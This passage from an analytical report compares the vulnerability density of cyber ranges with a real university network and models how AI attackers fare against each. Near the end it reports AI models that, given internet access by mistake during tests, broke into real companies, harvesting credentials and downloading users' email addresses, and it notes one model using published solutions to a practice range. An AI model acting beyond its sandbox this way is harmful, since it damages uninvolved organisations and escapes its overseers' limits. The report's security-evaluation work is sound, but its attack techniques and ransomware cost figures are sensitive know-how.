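Other ranges have a weakness on every host. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes tests on MHBench, a public set of simulated networks with 2 to 30 hosts. One of these networks has six hosts and at least six weaknesses. Its two web servers share a software flaw from 2017, and its four databases have a default password.

A larger network in the set has ten web servers, ten staff computers and ten databases. All the web servers have the same software flaw, and the web servers and staff computers all accept the same default password. That makes at least 30 weaknesses of only a few kinds on 30 hosts. Claude Opus 4.6 took over 20 of the hosts within an hour. When a defender protected one of the web servers, the attacker used another.

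The ten ranges in *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* come from public sites such as VulnHub, a collection of deliberately vulnerable machines. Some are puzzles about analysing evidence after an intrusion. Most of the others combine a way into a machine with a way to gain full control of it. In "cherry1", for example, an attacker gets in through a forgotten backup page and then exploits a program with too many rights. If that range is a single machine, as its description suggests, it has two weaknesses per host. GPT-5 solved 60% of the range challenges, and the other three models with published scores solved 30 to 50%.

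Another drawback of public ranges is that people publish solutions to them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* also tested Opus 4.6 on Dante, a commercial practice network with 15 machines and 27 flags. In one attempt the model captured 19 flags, but it had found published solutions online, and the researchers accepted only 14.

### Old systems in commercial ranges

The ranges that most resemble a company with a neglected network come from CYBER RANGES, a firm that runs exercises for governments and armies. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* used two of the firm's scenarios. The first imitates a technology company with about 20 hosts, an Active Directory domain and 22 user accounts.

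Opus 4.6 took over 11 of the 13 hosts it found there in just over four hours, without exploiting a software flaw. It used five weaknesses: a password in a configuration file, the same password on a second firewall, factory passwords on two monitoring systems, and a setting that stored domain passwords in a recoverable form. Five weaknesses on about 20 hosts is a density of about 0.25 per host. The attacker didn't need a separate weakness on most of the hosts, because one of the monitoring systems could run commands on the machines it monitored.

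In this scenario, a fictional earlier intruder also left extra user accounts, a hidden control page and a malicious program on one server. The second scenario, a hospital group and a government agency with about 15 hosts in total, has old malware on a domain controller and an administrator password that works on six hosts. The builders added the malware partly so that defenders could practise finding it, whereas nobody deliberately added Tarn's retired administrator.

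Such leftovers are less prominent in the other ranges. Neither the 12 kinds of technique in *AgentCyberRange* nor the challenge table in *CAIBench* includes an abandoned account. Several ranges contain old software flaws, including Shellshock from 2014. But a builder can install an old flaw on a new machine in minutes, and that machine has none of the history that makes Tarn's test bench hard to replace.

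The researchers then added AI defenders, with mixed results. In the small and large MHBench networks, a defender with full rights over every machine kept the attacker from capturing any flags. In the large network, it did this by blocking connections until the servers were unreachable, which a company couldn't do to servers its staff and customers use.

In the technology company, the defender lengthened the attack from four hours to twelve and cut the number of compromised hosts from eleven to six. The defender changed every password in the domain but left the factory password on a monitoring system whose logs had recorded the new domain passwords. The attacker read the logs and took over the domain.

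The defender kept the attacker out of the second scenario for nearly seven hours. Without a defender, Opus 4.6 had taken over the whole network, but that took about 48 hours over five sessions, and it got only 3 of the 15 hosts in the first four hours. The shorter time may therefore explain some of the defender's success.

### A live university network

The study by Lin and colleagues covers roughly 8,000 hosts on the computer science networks of a large American research university. Seven of the 12 subnets are open to the internet, and five are reachable only through a private connection. Most of the machines run Unix-type systems such as Linux, but there are also a few Windows computers and many small devices. The university scans for vulnerabilities every month with Qualys's software and sets repair deadlines based on severity.

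The network is therefore maintained and probably in better condition than Tarn's. It also differs from most company networks because its users sign in through a Linux-based system instead of Active Directory. The researchers did not add or remove anything.

Each of the ten professionals had an ordinary student's account, up to ten hours of working time and four days of access. Together they found 49 distinct weaknesses that the researchers confirmed. Each tester found between 3 and 13, including at least one critical weakness that gave system or administrator access.

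Many of the findings involved old or neglected systems. Testers found outdated versions of Dell's server management software, old mail and web servers, and a password in a shared folder that anyone could open. Six testers got into a server's remote-management board with the default password. Eight found Windows computers that anyone on the network could operate through a web page without signing in. Anyone could retrieve the details of 27,000 users from one directory.

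The measured production network had 49 weaknesses across 8,000 hosts, or about one for every 163 hosts. The minimum density in *AgentCyberRange*'s ranges is 45 times as high.

### Why 49 is a floor

The testers had at most 100 hours in total, or 45 seconds per host. Lin and colleagues point out that most penetration tests last one to two weeks.

The rules also discouraged testers from listing easy or unproven finds. Each weakness earned points for its severity and for the difficulty of finding and exploiting it:

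*points for an exploited weakness = severity + difficulty of finding + difficulty of exploiting*

If a tester confirmed a weakness but didn't exploit it, a fifth of the last term, the difficulty of exploitation, was subtracted from the score. One tester's report of an unpatched system earned 2.4 points: 2 for severity and 2 for finding it, minus 1.6 because exploiting it would have been hard. The same tester earned 14 points for getting into the remote-control board with the factory password. A tester who spent the time listing unpatched systems would have scored badly, although each system might be useful to an attacker.

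The 49 are also kinds of weakness, not individual occurrences. For example, one AI agent reported 14 open file shares as a single finding. Counting them separately would raise the university's density.

Some of the 49 weaknesses, however, are of little use to an attacker, such as web pages that list the files in a folder and servers that accept weak encryption. Going by the published titles and severity ratings, about 11 were critical, or one for every 730 hosts.

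### Estimating what the testers missed

The overlap between testers gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses nobody found. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of the next catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

Suppose one tester finds 10 weaknesses at Tarn and a second, working separately, finds 8, of which 4 are the same. The second tester found 40% of the first one's weaknesses. If the second tester also found 40% of all the weaknesses, Tarn has 20:

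*estimated total = first tester's finds × second tester's finds ÷ finds in common*

Together the two found 14 different weaknesses, so they missed about 6.

The formula assumes that all weaknesses are equally easy to find, which is false in practice. Two of the university's testers reported 8 and 7 weaknesses, and judging by the titles, 3 appear to be the same. The estimated total is 8 × 7 ÷ 3, or about 19, yet the ten testers together found 49. Both of these testers found the factory password and the open Windows computers, as did most of the others. Easy finds like these increase the overlap and make the estimate too low.

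A formula by the statistician Anne Chao relies less on the easy finds. It compares the number of weaknesses that exactly one tester found with the number that exactly two found:

*estimated number missed = (found by one tester)² ÷ (2 × found by two testers)*

If most weaknesses have only one finder and few have two, many others probably have none.

The ten professionals submitted 69 valid reports of the 49 weaknesses. Eight reports concerned the open Windows computers and six the factory password, which leaves 55 reports for the other 47 weaknesses. Lin and colleagues write that one or two testers found most of these 47. If that were true of all of them, eight would have had two finders and 39 would have had one. The estimated number missed would then be 39² ÷ 16, or about 95, for a total of about 144.

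Matching the reports by title suggests less overlap. Four weaknesses had exactly two finders, 41 had one, and a few had more. That puts the number missed at about 210 (41² ÷ 8) and the total at about 259. Reclassifying a handful of reports moved the estimated total from 144 to 259, so neither figure is precise.

Chao's estimate could be too low or too high. Some weaknesses are so hard to find that ten testers with ten hours each had almost no chance of finding them, which is why statisticians usually treat the estimate as a minimum. But the university's staff were repairing weaknesses that testers reported. If they fixed some before later testers arrived, the overlap between testers' findings would be too small and the estimate too high. The same would happen if testers specialised in different kinds of attack.

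### What the AI agents found

The AI agents' results provide a separate check. Lin and colleagues built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which one AI model directs a group of others. The better of the two versions they ran made nine valid reports in ten hours and placed second, behind the best professional, who had explored the public part of the network before the test began.

Judging by the titles, at least four of those nine weaknesses have no counterpart in the professionals' reports. One involved a controller for smart lights, and another involved a file server that, according to the agent, was already hosting malware. If the professionals found the other five, they found 56% of the agent's weaknesses. If they also found 56% of all the weaknesses in the network, their 49 findings give a total of about 88 (49 ÷ 0.56). This estimate rests on only nine findings, and it is probably low because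 people and agents both find the easy weaknesses.

People and agents missed different weaknesses. One of the university's older servers had a remote-control board with the same weakness as a board that six professionals got into. Its web page used encryption so outdated that modern browsers refused to load it, and the professionals who tried gave up. Both versions of ARTEMIS used a command-line program instead of a browser, set it to skip the security check, and got in. An inventory based on the professionals' reports would have listed no weakness on that board.

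Eight professionals found the open Windows computers, but the agents missed them because operating them meant clicking around a screen in a browser. ARTEMIS looked up known flaws in the remote-control device, reported two minor settings and moved on. In a later trial with hints, it found this weakness and three others that it had missed. Lin and colleagues concluded that ARTEMIS's main difficulty was recognising where a weakness might be, not exploiting it. In *AgentCyberRange*, GPT-5.5 also improved somewhat with hints, which suggests a similar difficulty.

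### Densities side by side

| Network | Hosts | Harmless hosts | Usable weaknesses | Weaknesses per host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHBench, small network | 6 | 0 | At least 6 | At least 1 |
| MHBench, large network | 30 | 0 | At least 30 | At least 1 |
| *AgentCyberRange*, eight ranges | 156 | 113 | At least 43 | At least 0.28 |
| Commercial technology company | About 20 | Unclear | At least 5 | At least 0.25 |
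| University, confirmed | About 8,000 | Unknown | 49 | 0.006 |
| University, Chao's estimate | About 8,000 | Unknown | 144 to 259 | 0.018 to 0.032 |

Every range in the table has a higher density of weaknesses than the university network, even on the highest estimate for the university. The smallest difference is about eightfold (0.25 for the range and 0.032 for the university).

Part of the gap arises because the range figures mostly count each weak host, while the university's figures count each kind of weakness once. The university would reach the density of *AgentCyberRange*'s ranges if each of an estimated 144 weaknesses were present on about 15 hosts. That is plausible for a default password on a common device, but not for a flaw in a single web application. Counting kinds of weakness would lower the ranges' figures, but the large MHBench network would still have about four on its 30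 hosts, or 0.13 per host, which is about four times the highest estimate for the university.

The comparison also includes only one production network, whose owner scans it every month and was willing to let strangers attack it. A company like Tarn may well have a higher density of weaknesses.

The university had more weaknesses in absolute numbers. An average range in *AgentCyberRange* has about 20 hosts, five or six of them on the attack path, while the university had at least 49 weaknesses. A few scanning programs picked out the services worth a closer look, so the testers could reach the critical hosts without examining most of the 8,000. All ten testers found a critical weakness within their ten hours.

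## Whether cyber ranges are easier or harder for AI attackers than real networks

Every range in that comparison had more weaknesses per host than the university network, but this doesn't settle which is easier to attack. A range may require an attacker to use its few weaknesses in a particular order, while a company's network may offer several ways to reach the same target. The arguments on both sides depend on assumptions that are true of some companies but not others.

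### Why a range might be easier

The builder of a cyber range plants an attack path, so a model that keeps searching has something to find, whereas an intruder at a well-maintained company might spend a week looking for a path that doesn't exist. But many neglected companies probably have a path too. CISA's red teams took over the domain at all five organisations described earlier, although CISA chose which exercises to publish.

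Test environments also break, which can lower a model's score. In one test that Anthropic reviewed, the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, before the model had solved the challenge. In another, the model made its target unreachable by giving it an address that another machine was using. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* reports that eight of ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 on Dante, the commercial practice network, captured at most one of the 27 flags because connections dropped or tools froze.

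Ranges are also small and dense, so an attacker wastes less time on useless machines than in a company's network. However, an AI model can leave most of the searching to a scanning program and work through the night. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which a model mistakenly had internet access, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company. The runs in such cases lasted 10 to 34 hours.

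The attacker in a cyber range usually starts inside the network. Bowley makes this point about Mythos Preview's success in "The Last Ones" in *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?*, and adds that the most common successful attacks still target people. Starting inside doesn't make the later steps any easier, but it means the range doesn't test whether the attacker can get in, and a criminal can buy that access.

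Finally, most ranges have no defenders, and AISI doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. These differences matter a great deal for a company with an alert security team but very little for Tarn. About a fifth of Britain's medium-sized businesses reported no monitoring.

A defender may do little to protect a company's network. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* repeated its technology-company scenario with a smaller model, alias2-mini, defending the network. The model detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus 4.6, but it changed none of the domain's passwords and left the factory passwords on the monitoring systems. Four hours in, it locked itself out of its machine. The attacker took over 11 hosts in 4 hours 45 minutes. It took over the same number in 4 hours 11 minutes when there was no defender.

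In the hospital and government scenario, the same defender put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the firewalls it was supposed to protect, yet the attacker took over nothing in more than four and a half hours. The researchers credit strong passwords and limits on repeated guessing, which the network had from the start. In an undefended attempt of similar length, the attacker took over only three hosts. Each of these results comes from a single run, and the defenders had a 30-minute head start and administrator passwords for every host. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell AI agents or cyber ranges.

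### Why a range might be harder

If a range has only one path, a model that misses one step gets no further. In the large MHBench network, an attacker could reach the ten databases only through a program listening on one port. Opus 4.6 took over all the web servers and staff computers but never found that program, so it captured none of the databases. A real company would probably have other routes to its databases, such as a backup server or an administrator's laptop.

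However, the number of steps in an attack chain can overstate its difficulty. An evaluator could describe the intrusion at Tarn in five steps, or in fifteen by counting every scan, sign-in and opened folder. Many of the 32 steps in "The Last Ones" may be just as routine.

A newly built cyber range has no account left over from a retired administrator and no machine that staff are afraid to switch off, unless its builders add them. The builders of the hospital scenario added old malware and a shared administrator password. An old network isn't always easier to attack, though, since its clutter can hide attack paths.

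Real attackers can also switch to another path or another victim. Switching victims helps ransomware gangs a lot, since they can make money from almost any company, but it does little for spies who want a particular ministry's files. Switching paths helps only if the new path needs different skills. If all the paths at Tarn involve attacking Active Directory, a model that can't do that will fail on all of them.

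Evaluators also have a reason to make ranges difficult, because they can't compare models with a test that every model passes. AISI responded to Mythos Preview's success by planning ranges with defences. Tarn's network doesn't get harder to attack each time a new model comes out. This incentive has less effect on ranges that copy attack paths from real clients, as SpecterOps's do.

### A model with invented numbers

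A simple calculation compares a long chain of easy steps with a short chain of hard ones. All the probabilities in it are invented. If every step has the same chance of success, *p*, and the steps are independent of one another, then:

*chance of completing a path = pⁿ*

where *n* is the number of steps. Suppose a range has one 32-step chain and a model succeeds at each step 97% of the time. It completes the chain 38% of the time. A firm has a path of only five steps, but the model succeeds at each one just 80% of the time, so it completes the path 33% of the time. The two results are close, although each step at the firm is nearly seven times as likely to fail.

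Now suppose the firm has three such paths:

*chance of completing at least one path = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ*

where *q* is the chance of completing one path and *k* is the number of paths. The model's chance of taking over the firm rises to 70%, nearly twice its chance in the range.

The same formula applies to an attacker who will accept any victim. If a model can break into 5% of firms, it has a 95% chance of failing against one firm chosen in advance, but a 92% chance of breaking into at least one if it tries 50.

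Defenders change these results by different amounts. Suppose that at each step they have a 5% chance of stopping the attacker:

| Attack | No defenders | 5% chance of being stopped at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Range, one path of 32 steps | 38% | 7% |
| Firm, one path of 5 steps | 33% | 25% |
| Firm, three paths of 5 steps | 70% | 49% to 58% |
| At least one of 50 firms | 92% | 86% |

The range's figure falls the most because the attacker has to get through 32 steps without being stopped, instead of five. The result for three paths is 58% if the defenders only close the path in use, and 49% if they remove the attacker from the network. The last row assumes that a takeover takes five steps at every firm.

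Adding defenders to a long range could therefore make it much harder to attack than a real firm with equally good defenders. The uniform 5% probably overstates this effect, because routine steps such as reading a file rarely set off an alarm.

The formulas also assume that the outcome of one attempt is unrelated to the outcome of the next, which is rarely true. Independent paths share no weakness, but a model's results on them can still be linked. If all three paths at the firm involve guessing a service account's password and the model doesn't know how to do that, it will fail on all three. If the outcomes are perfectly linked, three paths are no better than one, and the 70% drops back to 33%. The true figure would usually be in between.

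Failures can also be correlated across firms. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model's methods work at 10% of firms and a 50% chance that they work at none. On average, the model can still break into 5% of firms, but its chance of breaking into at least one of 50 is about 50%, compared with 92% if failures were independent. Trying 500 firms would hardly improve its chance.

Measured results also contradict the assumption that all steps are equally hard. Bowley, using AISI's paper, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 15.6 steps in "The Last Ones", with 22 in its best attempt and 11 in its worst. If every step were equally hard, that average would imply a success rate of about 95% per step. About one attempt in five would then finish all 32 steps, and the worst of ten attempts would usually complete three or fewer.

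The results of the actual attempts were much closer together, so most of the early steps must be nearly certain to succeed and a few later ones must be very hard. A model's chance of completing the range therefore depends mainly on those few steps. A company's network might have a way around them, or a different obstacle that the range doesn't test.

### Which question "easier" answers

A spy who wants one defence supplier's designs has to break into that supplier's network, however difficult that is. The fair comparison is with a single range, which is probably easier if the supplier maintains its network well. A ransomware gang can give up on any company that proves difficult and try the next. No range in the earlier comparison lets a model switch targets this way, so failure in one range is weak evidence that the model would be useless to a gang.

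The gang would also care about cost. Bowley estimates that a full attempt by Mythos Preview costs about $880, so at three successes in ten attempts, a complete takeover costs $2,900 to $3,500. A human expert would charge $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours' work. But AISI's post on Mythos Preview gives 20 hours, which would raise the expert's bill to between $2,500 and $3,800, so the expert would no longer be clearly cheaper. The later result of six successes in ten would halve the model's cost per takeover if each attempt cost the same.

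These costs are for a network the model can often compromise. At the hypothetical success rate of 5%, a gang would spend about $17,600 per victim, or less if it abandoned most failed attempts early.

Whether defenders monitor the network matters as much as the choice of target, because an undefended range resembles Tarn but not a bank with round-the-clock monitoring.

Breaking into a network is also different from taking it over. On the small MHBench network, a defender on one of the two web servers delayed the attacker's first captured flag from 29 minutes to 53, but the attacker still took four of the six flags within the hour. If a company keeps its customer database on its web server, the first break-in may already be a disaster, but a range scored by progress towards control of the whole network would record it as an early step.

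In the university study, every tester found a critical weakness within ten hours, but none had to take over the whole university, so the study measured something closer to first entry. AISI estimates 20 hours for "The Last Ones", and comparing the two times would make the university look easier partly because its task was smaller.

### Companies that AI models entered by mistake

In 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations during security tests. The tests were meant to run in sealed environments, but the models had internet access by mistake. These cases show which weaknesses the models exploited in real systems.

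Anthropic reported three cases in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It described the techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no sign-in, as basic. One victim was a security company whose scanner installs new software packages to check them for malware. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package that, when the scanner ran it, collected credentials the scanner could access. The model used them to reach the company's database.

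Another company had left a debug page, which programmers use to find faults, open to the internet with credentials on it. Its application was also vulnerable to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into text submitted to a website.

Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reported a fourth case in September. According to Anthropic, the model found a password in a file on a machine it could already access, and the password gave it administrator rights. Leaving the password in that file was the same mistake as in Tarn's backup script.

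Google's cases were similar. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that in May 2026 Google's Gemini model guessed a password to enter one company's service. At the other two companies, it used credentials it found in public online repositories. TelecomTalk's *Google Gemini Hacked Three Companies During a Cybersecurity Test* quotes Google describing the targets as three websites. According to IBM, Meta disclosed another case, in which a model exploited a vulnerability in an outside service. Irregular, the security company that ran the test, said the attack wasn't sophisticated.

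The models gained access through guessable or exposed credentials at no fewer than six of these eight organisations. This fits the earlier evidence from penetration tests, although those tests mostly concerned what happens after an intruder gets in.

The remaining Anthropic case, in which a real company had nearly the same name as a fictional target, comes closest to a direct comparison between a test and a real network. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 1,800 actions attacking the test target without finding the flag. It then came across the real company, and about 25 actions later it was downloading users' email addresses.

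The real company was far easier for the model than the exercise. But the company may have been unusually weak, since the model found accounts there that earlier intruders had apparently created, with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects other AI models created them. The exercise was also a capture-the-flag challenge with a single hidden answer, so it isn't a good substitute for a whole range.

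These cases don't show how often the models get into real networks. The disclosures cover organisations that the models got into, and there is no matching list of those that kept them out. Dividing one company by the 9,000 scanned targets wouldn't give a valid rate either, because many addresses can belong to one organisation, and the model stopped after it recognised a real company.

The models also reached these organisations by chance, and they are not representative of firms in general. One shared a name with a fictional company, another had an address close to a test machine's, and the security company ran software from strangers as part of its business.

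The cases also provide little evidence about internal networks, since the weaknesses were mostly in websites, databases and cloud accounts. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Gemini stopped in each case before doing further damage, so nobody knows whether it could have taken over a domain.

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. That would be expected if few companies read their logs, but two cases are too few to show how common this is. The disclosed break-ins also exclude attacks that defenders blocked at the start.

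### What range builders could copy from real networks

Range builders already copy individual weaknesses from real networks. *BlueSTAR* (2026) uses two ranges that each have a full Windows domain and the certificate-template flaw described earlier, which it calls widespread in real companies. But each range also contains an industrial control system that an attacker can reach only through one Linux gateway.

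Ranges would be more realistic if weaknesses were as common in them as in real networks. A builder could randomly choose which machines are missing which patches, in the proportions that repair records show, instead of picking one old flaw to install. The share of accounts with leaked passwords could also come from real data, such as the 4% in the median directory that Verizon examined. Two of every ten versions of a range for a medium-sized company could have no monitoring, to match the British survey. Some versions should have no attack path, so that a model can't assume there is one.

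Testing an attacker who will accept any victim would require a group of networks. An evaluator could give a model 50 small networks, most of them well maintained, and record how many it tries before it takes one over. This would measure the 5% and the 92% that the invented example assumes.

Separate percentages for each weakness don't show which weaknesses occur together, and companies with poorly maintained networks tend to have many at once. Suppose an attack path needs three weaknesses, each present at 30% of firms. If the same firms have all three, 30% of firms have the path. A builder who added each weakness independently to 30% of ranges would create the path in only 2.7% of them, which would make companies look far safer than they are.

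Copying a whole network, as SpecterOps's LudusHound does with a company's directory, avoids this problem. But companies that agree to be copied probably maintain their networks better than those that refuse.

Range builders could also copy a weakness from the Google cases, credentials left in public repositories. These repositories are outside the company's network, so a sealed range would need an imitation of the public internet with a code-sharing site. Connecting the range to the real internet would be simpler, but Anthropic's incidents show that this is dangerous. Even in a sealed range, the builder should check that the fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one.
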